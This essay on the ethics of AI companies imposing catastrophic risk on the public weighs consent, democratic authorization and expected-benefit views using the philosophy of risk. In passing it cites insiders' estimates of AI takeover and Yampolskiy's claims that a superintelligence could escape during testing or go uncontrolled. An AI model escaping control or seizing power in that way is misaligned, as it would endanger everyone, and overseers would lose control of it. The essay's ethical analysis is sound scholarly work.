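# Consent and democratic authorization as conditions for imposing AI risk on the public

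## What it means to impose AI risk, and what consent and authorization are

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, are working on systems that some of their leaders and staff think could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. The people exposed to that danger did not choose it. Philosophers have faced the same problem in medicine, industrial hazards and climate engineering, and they disagree about what could make such exposure acceptable: each person's agreement, a democratic community's decision, or simply a good enough balance of expected benefit over expected harm.

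In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the release of an AI model to a risk proposed by a taxi driver. A passenger is riding with two close family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether they should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline. He then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. The hoped-for result was a useful product for many millions of people, but there was also some chance of disaster if the model proved both able and inclined to seize control from humans.

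Häggström finds three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are larger on both sides, since GPT-5 might do vastly more good than saving five minutes and might kill eight billion people instead of four. And the driver asks, while Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives are at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

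Two of these differences do not settle the matter. The unknown odds may be far below 1% as well as far above it, although a cautious person could treat the wide range as a reason to wait. Larger stakes mean larger benefits as well as larger losses, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may think it a better trade than the taxi driver's. The failure to ask is different because it would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds and the benefits, and even though Altman, like the driver, is risking his own life too.

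### How large insiders think the risk is

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People in the industry often express it as "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Several senior figures gave such guesses in 2025 and 2026, though not all about the same event.

When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his number, he disliked the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). His wording leaves open how badly. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was more definite, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn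 AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes his post and one from his colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Hubinger was speaking of future systems, and GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models low.

The size of a risk estimate depends on which event it covers. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for a broader event, that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage (Wilkins 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). Christiano thought the odds of a takeover would be something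 like a coin flip if developers simply built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20%. He added that if things went wrong he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", Axios reported. Musk can accept that danger for himself but not for anyone else. In July 2026, Altman declined to name a figure and did not rule out the worst case, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

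Other prominent people in the field think the danger is negligible or nearly so. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and suggested that some companies talk about safety in the hope of favourable regulation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It also quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who says that anyone who offers a number is "really just making a wild guess", though his own estimate is 10% to 20%.

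No method exists for choosing among these figures, and people on each side have a financial interest in being believed. If Huang is right, there is very little risk to consent to. But an executive who believes there is a 10% or 25% chance of disaster has to justify imposing that risk by his own estimate, not Huang's. So far no electorate has voted on whether to accept the risk. Häggström thinks only well-informed elections fought on the issue could supply collective consent, and he saw no such elections in 2025.

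### Four questions about one act

Imposing a risk means exposing other people to a chance of harm through one's own actions, whether or not the harm occurs. Häggström gives an example from 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know this then, so in that sense they gambled with everyone's life.

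The same reasoning applies to an AI company that builds a model it has reason to think is dangerous. Even if the model causes no harm, the company may still have imposed a risk. The risk also doesn't have to come from a single release. If Hubinger is right that present models pose little danger, most of it comes from the continuing effort to build stronger ones.

Four separate questions arise about any such act, and people who argue about AI often run them together.

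- Is it *legal*? The answer depends on the statutes, regulations and court rulings in force.
- Is it *permissible*, that is, morally allowed? Lying to a friend usually breaks no law and is wrong anyway.
- Does the decider have *legitimacy*, meaning the right to make this decision on behalf of those it governs? A city council has that right over speed limits. A taxi driver has no comparable right over the lives of passengers.
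- Have the people exposed given their *consent*?

Whether an act is permissible, whether people have consented to it, and whether those deciding have the right to decide are separate questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. Changes in traffic rules alter the number of road deaths, yet hardly anyone thinks that each citizen must agree to them first. Consent also does not make everything permissible. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, a paper on deliberate interventions in the climate system, cites slavery as something that consent cannot normally justify. He also points out that a legitimate institution can make an illegitimate decision. An AI company might therefore obey every law that applies to it, and have the agreement of all its customers, without having any right to decide for the public.

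Democratic authorization is a matter of legitimacy. It is a political community's decision, made through procedures that give members an equal say, to allow an act that exposes them to risk. It differs from consent because it can bind people who voted against it. One of the main disputes is whether it can also make the act permissible towards those people.

### What makes consent valid

The fullest account of consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines consent as a person's agreement to someone else doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to surgery. Valid consent must also be informed, competent and voluntary.

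Informed consent depends on both what the doctor discloses and what the patient understands. Lies invalidate consent, and so does a true explanation in Latin that the patient cannot follow. But bioethicists generally accept that a volunteer can give informed consent to an early trial of a drug whose side effects are still unknown. Likewise, the lack of reliable odds for AI risk does not by itself make consent impossible, provided that developers tell people how little they know. Candour is the harder condition to meet. According to Axios, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. If that is accurate, people who relied on the public statements were not fully informed.

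Competence means the capacity to make the decision in question. When patients lack it, medicine has substitutes for their consent, such as a proxy's decision or instructions the patient wrote in advance. A danger to all of humanity also affects infants and people with severe dementia, so even if every competent adult were polled, someone else would have to answer on behalf of many of the people exposed.

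Consent is voluntary only if the person is free to refuse, so a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree makes their consent involuntary. Philosophers disagree about people who have no decent alternative, such as a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some regard that consent as involuntary. Others reply that an offer undermines consent only if it takes options away, which the trial does not. AI companies have not made even that kind of offer to most people. Refusing to use AI products does not remove the risk, because an AI catastrophe would kill non-users along with users. People also could not withdraw consent after a permanent loss of human control, whereas research subjects may leave a trial at any point.

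According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent increases with how dangerous an intervention is, how much it affects a person's life, and how controversial the values involved are. Public health measures, however, go ahead with little or no individual consent. Catastrophic AI risk is hard to place on this scale. It is graver than the risk of any medical operation, which supports the strictest standard, but it falls on whole populations at once, as a traffic rule does. A traffic rule, unlike a company's decision, has the advantage of coming from a public authority.

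### Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent

Wong distinguishes three models of consent that writers on risk and technology policy already used, and examines how well each suits geoengineering. As with AI, one actor's decision about geoengineering can change the conditions of life for everyone, and many people would have no way to opt out.

Explicit consent is permission that a person actually gives, knowing what is at stake and free to refuse. A company seeking it for AI would have to tell each person what its researchers fear and hope for, and ask whether it may train the next model. Future generations cannot give this consent. Wong also thinks it is practically impossible to reach everyone a global technology affects, and implausible that they would all agree, which matters a great deal if one refusal is enough to stop the project.

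Implied consent is permission that someone infers from conduct. On Wong's account, people who have accepted one technology may be taken to accept another with a comparable level of risk. Their purchases can also serve as evidence. A developer might argue that people who pay for its chatbot have accepted the dangers of AI. But a customer who signs up for help with emails has agreed to that service as described, and the inference does not apply to people who never signed up.

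The comparison with other technologies is even less favorable to the developer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, so at the insiders' own estimates, the comparison suggests that the public would refuse the risk from AI. Wong also has broader doubts about the model, because it needs an objective measure of whether two risks are similar and assumes that the values people show in a market also guide them outside it and stay the same over time. Even if all that were true, experts could infer the public's consent without speaking to the public, which Wong thinks invites technocracy.

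Hypothetical consent is the permission people would give under stated conditions. The conditions may be ideal, with fully rational people choosing under fair rules, or closer to the real world, with its scarcity and unequal power. Applied to AI, the argument might be that rational people who did not know their own age, health or country would accept a small chance of extinction in return for cures to most diseases. Even if they would, nobody has actually agreed to anything. If the risk is justified because the imagined choice is fair, the word "consent" adds nothing to the justification. Wong also doubts that people with incompatible ideas of a good life could all accept one description of the imagined choice, especially for a technology that may change what a human life is like.

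Doctors rely on a form of hypothetical consent when an unconscious patient needs emergency treatment, because they cannot ask the patient. Most of the people whom AI puts at risk are conscious, and a government or company that wanted to know whether they consent could at least begin to ask them.

People tend to choose among these models according to their politics. Wong cites a suggestion by Steve Rayner, who studied how institutions handle risk, that explicit consent suits direct democracy, implied consent suits markets and hypothetical consent suits hierarchies. A decision can therefore be legitimate even if the public did not make it directly. Someone who believes in representative government, for example, may be satisfied if people would accept the institution that decides. An AI company cannot yet use that defence, because it represents its shareholders at most.

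### Consent to an institution and consent to a risk

Wong distinguishes two roles for consent, and an argument that succeeds for one may fail for the other. The first, which he describes as primarily political, is to give an institution the right to decide or to make one of its decisions legitimate. This is the consent of the governed in liberal political theory. The second, which he describes as primarily moral, is to justify a risk to the individual who bears it, as a patient's agreement justifies an operation. Wong concentrates on the political role, but holds that even where a project is legitimate in general, "we still owe a moral justification" to the individuals it endangers.

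Suppose that a parliament, after an honest campaign, licensed a company to build an AI system with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A citizen who had voted against the licence might accept that parliament had the right to decide and still ask what justified the danger to her and her children. Pointing to the vote would answer her only if membership in a democracy includes accepting risks of that size on the majority's word. The taxi passengers' case is simpler because no institution stands between them and the driver, so the only consent involved is their own.

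The main positions on AI risk differ over which of these justifications a developer needs. Those who prioritize individual rights say that nobody may impose a catastrophic risk on a person who has not agreed to it. Those who judge acts by their expected results say the risk is permissible if the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms by enough, whether or not anyone has agreed. Defenders of democratic authorization say a political community may accept the risk for everyone in it, including those who vote against it, as long as every member has an equal say.

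## The view that every person exposed must consent

The strictest view of risk holds that every person has a right not to be put in danger by others, and that only she can waive it. On this view, a company may expose people to a possible catastrophe only if each of them agrees. Neither large benefits to others nor a majority vote can replace a person's agreement, because her right would not protect her if it lapsed whenever other people stood to gain.

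### A right not to be put at risk

Philosophers often use a crime that injures no one to defend a right not to be exposed to risk. A man puts one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour sleeps on. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, observes that no amount of enjoyment could justify the man's act, that a bystander could have used force to stop him, and that the state could punish him. These are usual signs that someone has infringed a right. The neighbour was not harmed, so the obvious candidate is a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm.

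In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the "Risk Thesis", the claim that people have a right against risk, partly because it explains why consent matters. An experimenter may expose a willing volunteer to radiation but not someone who has refused. If people have this right, the difference is that only the volunteer has waived it.

A sceptic may reply that a risk that comes to nothing leaves nobody worse off. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) describes a version of this point made by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. In one example, experience shows that a toxin in factory air gives about 25% of adult men a severe lung disease. Each worker either has the traits that make him vulnerable or lacks them, so the figure reflects ignorance about the individual men, not an injury they all share. Perry still thinks that exposing the workers can infringe their rights, because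 people have an interest in being secure from harm as well as in not being harmed.

In "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson describes accidentally causing her neighbour's death by turning on her stove. As Zimmerman (2006) summarises her view in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, she ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. McCarthy holds that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, not its actual ones. On his approach, if an AI company got through the next ten years without a catastrophe, that would not prove it had been entitled to take the risk.

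Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* takes its title from an old comparison in the debate over AI. One bullet in six chambers gives about a 17% chance of death, slightly below the highest estimates Musk and Amodei have given for an AI disaster. But AI developers hope for enormous benefits and do not want to hurt anyone. McCarthy thinks such intentions can matter, and that they help explain why playing roulette on someone is worse than driving past him.

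Smith disagrees. He imagines that the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour with a very low chance of firing. The man has no wish to endanger his neighbour, yet his act is hardly any better. A developer's good intentions therefore matter little by themselves. The possible benefits matter more, since a cure for cancer is worth far more than a slice of toast. A defender of the strict view will answer that the developer is still endangering some people to cure others.

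### Critics who say the companies lack permission

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, argues in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their systems. Torres imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America, and the head of McDonald's announcing a 25% chance that everyone who eats its burgers in the next year will die. The authorities would rush to stop both. The fertilizer is the better comparison, because people can avoid burgers. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* makes the same point using a neighbour's dangerous chemistry, and says the only sane response is to call 911.

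Torres uses the language of consent, but the argument depends on majorities. Torres cites opinion surveys as evidence that people refuse, and expects that the public would end the enterprise if it could vote on it. If most people came to support superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), that argument would fail, whereas an individual right would still protect everyone who had refused. Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, also argues that the companies lack the public's permission. She takes the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as her models and asks for democratic input and global oversight, which would not require every person's consent.

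Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants a permanent ban on building general superintelligence. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he argued that nobody will be able to control such a system, and compared building one to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. "Don't do that type of experiment," he said. He objects to the danger itself, so his objection would stand even if people consented. But he also holds that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. If he is right, a company seeking consent could not describe the risk it was asking people to accept. Volunteers in early drug trials accept similar uncertainty, but only on their own behalf.

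*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imagined society with a rule closer to the strict view, a strong taboo against AI systems that affect people without asking them. Narrow systems, such as the algorithms that run social media feeds, may act on the public freely, but artificial general intelligence may only suggest actions for a human to approve, or act inside closed settings where everyone affected has agreed. The taboo covers what a system does once it exists. If Yampolskiy is right that a system may be able to escape during testing, the test exposes people outside to risk before anyone can ask them about a particular action.

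### Whether using a chatbot counts as consent

AI developers accused of exposing people to risk without asking for consent can reply that hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use their products, and that most other people have not protested.

Samuel gives three reasons not to infer consent from use. Many users know little about the systems' drawbacks or risks. Many also feel they have no choice, just as she stays on the social network X only because her job as a journalist seems to require it. And someone who wants help with a grocery list has not agreed to let anyone build a machine that outperforms humans at everything. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, likewise thinks that fear of being left behind drives people to adopt AI with little idea of where their participation will lead.

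The first two reasons are weaker than the third. Some users are well informed and under no pressure, and their decision to use a chatbot may be valid consent to the chatbot. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) accepts that buying a product made with engineered nanomaterials, whose health effects are still uncertain, may be a form of consent to that product's risks, though much depends on how openly the producer deals with the customer. But a product's risks to its buyer differ from the risks of the next ten years of AI research. A subscriber's payments may help fund that research, but they don't show that the subscriber approves of it, just as a pacifist's taxes don't show approval of the army they help fund.

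The gap between what people agree to and what follows is already a problem on the smaller scale of personal data. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), the traditional idea of consent assumes that permission is specific and reversible and that its consequences are foreseeable. When a person lets a company use recordings of her voice, her permission may meet none of these conditions, because a generative model can produce endless new material from the recordings. Permission inferred from a chatbot subscription falls even further short of all three if it is supposed to cover a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

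Even an ideal user could consent only for herself. If a billion people read every warning, weighed it calmly and told the companies to go ahead, they would waive their own rights but not those of the other seven billion people.

In his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract", David Hume answered a political version of the argument that silence is consent. Defenders of government by consent claimed that people agree to a ruler's authority by staying in the country. Hume replied that a poor peasant with no foreign language and no savings is hardly free to leave. He wrote that one might as well claim a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

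People exposed to AI risk are in a worse position than Hume's passenger, because he can leave the ship, though doing so would kill him, while giving up AI products does nothing to reduce their exposure. As Spruit and colleagues write of autonomous choice in general, "Reflection cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives." Silence can be consent in some settings, such as a meeting where the chair asks for objections and waits, and members who know the rules keep quiet. No AI company has asked the world for objections in this way, and many people have objected anyway.

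### The paralysis problem

If neither using AI products nor staying silent counts as consent, AI companies have not obtained consent from most of the people they expose to risk. But nobody else who exposes people to risk obtains it either. This is a difficulty for the strict view, and philosophers call it the paralysis problem.

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm.
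2. Infringing a right is always wrong unless its holder consents.
3. A driver exposes each pedestrian she passes to some small risk of injury or death.
4. She does not have the pedestrians' consent and has no practical way of getting it.
5. So she acts wrongly every time she drives.

The same reasoning would rule out making toast, because a toaster fire could kill the neighbour. Smith puts the chance at around one in billions, but it is not zero. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as nearly absolute, admitted that risk poses serious problems for theories like his. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks the problem seems fatal to a right against risk without an adequate account of where the right begins.

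Since driving is plainly permissible, some part of the argument must be wrong. Defenders of the right have proposed limiting it to large risks, allowing people to infringe it for good enough reasons if they pay compensation, or replacing individual consent with membership in a fair system of shared risks. Each of these changes would permit driving, but an AI company needs to know whether any of them would also permit the risks it imposes.

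### A threshold of probability

If people have a right only against high risks, making toast and driving carefully are permitted and Russian roulette is still wrong, but this view needs a threshold, and any threshold gives odd results. Smith imagines that the man with the revolver first picks it at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. His neighbour's chance of dying is then one in 600,000. That would be below a threshold of one in 500,000, yet a bystander could still rightly stop him.

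McCarthy describes a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical. If he tips it into a pond, one neighbour bears a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one in a million risk. Using the river can be expected to kill one person, and if the individual risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. Yet if a risk infringes someone's right only when it exceeds a threshold between one in a million and one in 100,000, only using the pond infringes anyone's right, so the river looks like the better choice.

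As with the river, a risk of extinction can be small for each person but large in total. An AI project with a one in a million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. A developer could also stay under the threshold by counting each release separately, even though ten thousand releases, each with a one in a million chance of killing everyone, carry a combined risk of about 1%.

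If the insiders' own estimates are right, none of these refinements is needed. A 10% risk is 50,000 times as large as one in 500,000, and no one has proposed a threshold anywhere near 10%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who estimated the probability of catastrophe from 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards. The estimates were still above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five. The list includes risks such as cyberattacks, so these are not forecasts of extinction. But according to the study, many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A developer who argues that the risk falls below the threshold for requiring consent therefore has to agree with Huang, who thinks the danger is imaginary, and disagree with much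 of the industry.

The philosopher Steigleder tries to determine which risks people may impose on others without relying on probability alone, by asking how a general rule would affect people's lives. A ban on driving or cooking would severely restrict everyone's freedom, so people may impose the risks that go with ordinary activity. If generally permitting a risk would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed, each person has a right not to be exposed to it without sufficient reason. A ban on building superintelligence would restrict a few companies and leave ordinary life as it is, so frontier AI is among the risks that need a sufficient reason.

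Smith proposes judging a risk by whether the harm would be a normal outcome or one that calls for an explanation. A toaster that burns a house down calls for an explanation, such as faulty wiring, whereas a revolver that fires its only bullet has worked normally. For AI, the question is whether a takeover would be a freak malfunction or the normal result of building something smarter than its makers. Yampolskiy thinks it would be normal, arguing that complex software always fails somewhere and that one failure would be enough. People can debate this question without agreeing on the probability of a takeover, which is an advantage of the test, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks engineers can make AI as dependable as a toaster.

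### Rights that others may infringe at a price

McCarthy accepts that people have a right against even the smallest risk, but denies that rights are absolute. He imagines needing a dose of a drug to save his life when the only supply belongs to someone who is away on holiday. He may take it, although this infringes the owner's right, and he must make it up to the owner afterwards. On this account, people may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right it is.

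McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain one-unit harm. The burden of a passing car is so slight that the ordinary benefits of driving outweigh it. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as a badly injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so bad that normally no amount of good will justify it without their consent.

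Smith objects that, on this view, a right gives a person little protection, since a neighbour's wish for toast is enough to justify infringing it. The objection has less force for AI, where the burden on those exposed is substantial. For someone with fifty years left to live, a 10% chance of death is as bad on McCarthy's measure as losing five years for certain. It is hard to think of an ordinary activity that would justify one private party in taking five years of another's life without asking.

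McCarthy also explains why drivers need not ask permission from the people they put at risk. Someone whose act is justified by its benefits should still seek consent if she can, unless doing so would be unduly onerous, and finding everyone who bears a tiny risk usually would be. An AI company might make the same argument, since it could not practically ask everyone in the world. But the difficulty of asking excuses only acts whose benefits already justify the risk.

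Compensating people for the risk also has serious problems. Nozick considered letting people take risks as long as they paid for the damage, but saw that everyone would then live in fear of injuries that others were free to inflict for a fee. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A company could instead pay in advance. If it valued each life at only $1 million and put the risk at 1%, it would owe each person $10,000. The total would be $80 trillion, well over half of the world's annual economic output. And unless people could refuse the money and avoid the risk, the company would be forcing them to sell their safety.

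### Fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, thinks risky acts should be judged as parts of a social practice rather than one at a time. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that a social practice may override it under two conditions. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter quote them in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (2019). First, the exposure must be part of a practice that persistently seeks justice and works to the exposed person's advantage, and she must accept the practice in the sense that she uses its benefits. Second, she must have as much influence over her exposure as everyone similarly exposed can have without losing the benefits that justify it.

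Driving meets Hansson's conditions, because people who bear the risk of traffic generally gain from a society with cars, and most can influence the rules of the road. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. One person may accept dangers at work that another escapes, while the second lives near a polluting factory whose products both use. Hansson's requirement of justice is meant to exclude arrangements that exploit some people even though they leave everyone slightly better off, such as dangerous jobs that pay just enough to live on. The requirement that people have influence rules out even a kind dictator who distributes risks fairly.

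Frontier AI arguably meets the first condition in part, since many people use the products and nearly everyone may gain if the technology fulfils its promise. But a farmer who has never used a chatbot has not accepted the practice through use, and she bears the same risk of extinction as the heaviest user. There is also little exchange of risk. Drivers endanger one another, but the farmer poses no comparable danger to the companies' owners, who stand to take a large share of the profits. Whether the practice benefits her on balance depends on how likely the harms and benefits are, and the companies' own staff disagree about that.

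The second condition is even harder to meet. Extinction would kill everyone, so the people similarly exposed include AI executives such as Altman and Amodei. They have far more influence over the risk than a nurse in Lagos, and no one has shown that AI's benefits would disappear if that influence were spread more evenly. Frontier AI therefore fails Hansson's test as the industry is now run. It could come closer to passing if the public gained real control over how fast and how far companies develop AI, but that would be a collective decision rather than each person's consent.

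The test is demanding outside AI too. Rogers and colleagues applied it to three forms of preventive medicine, including an ideal breast-screening service. Although they found the test difficult to use, they concluded that at least some preventive practices are not ethically justifiable because they expose healthy people to the risk of a diagnosis that does them more harm than good. The test may be too strict if some health services fail it. But each person can decline an appointment with those services, unlike an AI risk imposed on the public.

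### Whether a group can give informed consent

Although Hansson gives each person a right against risk, he does not think companies should collect everyone's informed consent. He has three objections to extending informed consent from medicine to decisions that affect whole groups.

One objection to requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk is that they cannot always be identified. A doctor knows who the patient is, but the builders of a dam or a factory cannot say precisely whom it will affect. This objection is weaker for extinction than for almost any other risk, because the affected group includes every living person. Getting consent from all of them would still be a huge task, and getting it from people not yet born is impossible.

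Informed consent also gives each person a veto. A patient who refuses an operation stops it, and her refusal leaves no one else worse off. Hansson argues that if everyone near a planned railway had the same power, no one could build railways.

Hansson's most important objection is that consent comes too late. In medicine, a patient accepts or refuses a treatment that someone else has chosen, but people affected by a large project ought to help shape it and work out the alternatives. A form asking "May we build superintelligence?" would leave out some of the most important options. Yampolskiy, for example, would have developers train separate systems for separate problems, such as predicting how proteins fold, and never build a general one. Someone who would refuse superintelligence might accept that, but couldn't say so by answering yes or no. Hansson allows, however, that a company can seek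 informed consent from its individual customers and employees, which fits the distinction between agreeing to use a chatbot and agreeing to the AI race.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius answers the objection about the veto by arguing that a veto is sometimes appropriate even in collective decisions. Where it is not, he argues, each person's power over the decision should depend on how much she has at stake. It would be perverse, for instance, to let a landowner block the use of a plot that means nothing to him when other people need it to survive. Someone whose life is in danger has a far stronger claim to a say in the decision.

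Applied to AI, Varelius's proposal gives every person a great deal of power, since each has a life to lose, but it may not give everyone a veto. A patient with a fatal disease that AI might cure also has her life at stake, and she may want the companies to hurry. If she and a person who refuses the risk both have the strongest possible interest, the proposal favours neither, and someone has to decide between them by another method.

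### Eight billion vetoes

If 8 billion people were asked to consent to the project and each decided independently, at least one would almost certainly refuse, even if each person's chance of refusing were only one in a million. The expected number of refusals would be 8,000. The chance that nobody refuses would be (1 − 1/1,000,000) raised to the power of 8 billion, or about e^−8,000. Written as a decimal, that number has more than 3,400 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

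If people decided independently, the project would have a 50 percent chance of unanimous consent only if each person's chance of refusing were about one in 11.5 billion. In practice they don't, and a persuasive campaign could win over millions at once. But it would still have to win over everyone, including people who distrust all technology and people who refuse in the hope of being paid. No project on this scale could get unanimous consent, however good it is.

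The impossibility of getting everyone's consent counts against requiring it only if there is some independent reason to think the act permissible. Critics reject the consent view because, they argue, a condition that nothing could ever meet cannot be what separates right from wrong. But suppose a man wants to play Russian roulette with a whole city and complains that he will never get all its residents to agree. He is right that they won't all agree, and it follows that he must not do it.

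If an asteroid were on course to destroy the Earth, few people would let a single refusal stop a mission to deflect it, even if the mission had a small chance of failing in a way that made the impact worse. A defender of the right not to be put at risk without consent can accommodate this case, because the mission leaves the person who refuses safer than she would otherwise be. Even Nozick left room to infringe rights to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". This defence does not cover everyday acts such as driving or making toast, which also put others at some risk. Those acts do defeat the strictest version of the view, on which any risk to anyone requires that person's agreement.

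The defensible version of the view is McCarthy's, on which consent is necessary whenever the benefits of a risk do not sufficiently outweigh the burden on each person who bears it. The veto calculation is not an objection to this version. It implies that a company whose project is not justified by its benefits will never be able to justify it by getting everyone's consent. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a formal study of how to derive a society's consent from that of its members, requires sufficient support rather than unanimity, but the resulting collective decision binds people who refused.

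Developers may say that their project resembles the asteroid mission, because everyone alive will die of something and AI might prevent many of those deaths. The comparison holds only if building AI makes the person who refuses safer on balance, in her own judgment or at least on an honest estimate of the odds. It also blurs the distinction, on which the consent view depends, between a misfortune that others may have a duty to fight, such as a fatal disease, and a risk that someone imposes. A company that endangers a patient's neighbour to fight the patient's disease is imposing a risk on the neighbour, and the patient's right to help, if she has one, does not obviously include help of that kind. Anyone who denies that this distinction matters will judge the project by its expected results alone.

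## The view that a good enough expected outcome makes consent unnecessary

Governments build roads and add fluoride to drinking water without asking each person first, because they expect the benefits to be far greater than the harm. Some philosophers would judge all risks this way. They argue that if the expected benefits of a risk outweighed the expected harm when someone imposed it, the person exposed has no complaint and nobody needed her permission.

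Proponents of this view disagree about who the risk must be a good bet for. Utilitarians add up everyone's possible gains and losses, weighted by probability, and choose the act with the best total. This rule easily permits driving, but it could also permit killing a few people whenever enough others gained a little. A more demanding version requires the risk to be a good bet for each person separately.

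### A good bet for each person

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the main statement of contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time and do not add them together. They therefore hold that a doctor who can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare a million strangers a headache must save Ann.

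Contractualism has trouble with risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. If we judge a rule that permits driving by its actual results, which philosophers call the *ex post* test, Bob has a stronger objection to it than anyone has to a ban. Losing one's life is worse than losing the use of a car. Driving in a large city is almost certain to kill someone, so on this test contractualism would seem to forbid it. If we judge the rule by people's prospects beforehand, which is the *ex ante* test, Bob's tiny risk of death was well worth the benefits.

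Johann Frick defends the ex ante test in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), using a case that Rüger sets out in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand children would be expected to die with the second vaccine, so the first is better by the ex post test, but Frick favours the second.

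He considers each child separately. If a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the first vaccine gives her 8 for certain, while the second has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A guardian who cared only about her would choose the second. The same calculation applies to each of the other 999,999 children, so the authorities can tell every family, including the bereaved ones, that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had, and this justification does not depend on anyone's consent.

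Scanlon originally used the ex post test but has since changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's paper. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also recommends the ex ante test, but he does not think a general benefit is enough. In his view, officials may weigh total costs against total benefits only if no individual has a reasonable complaint about the risks she has to bear.

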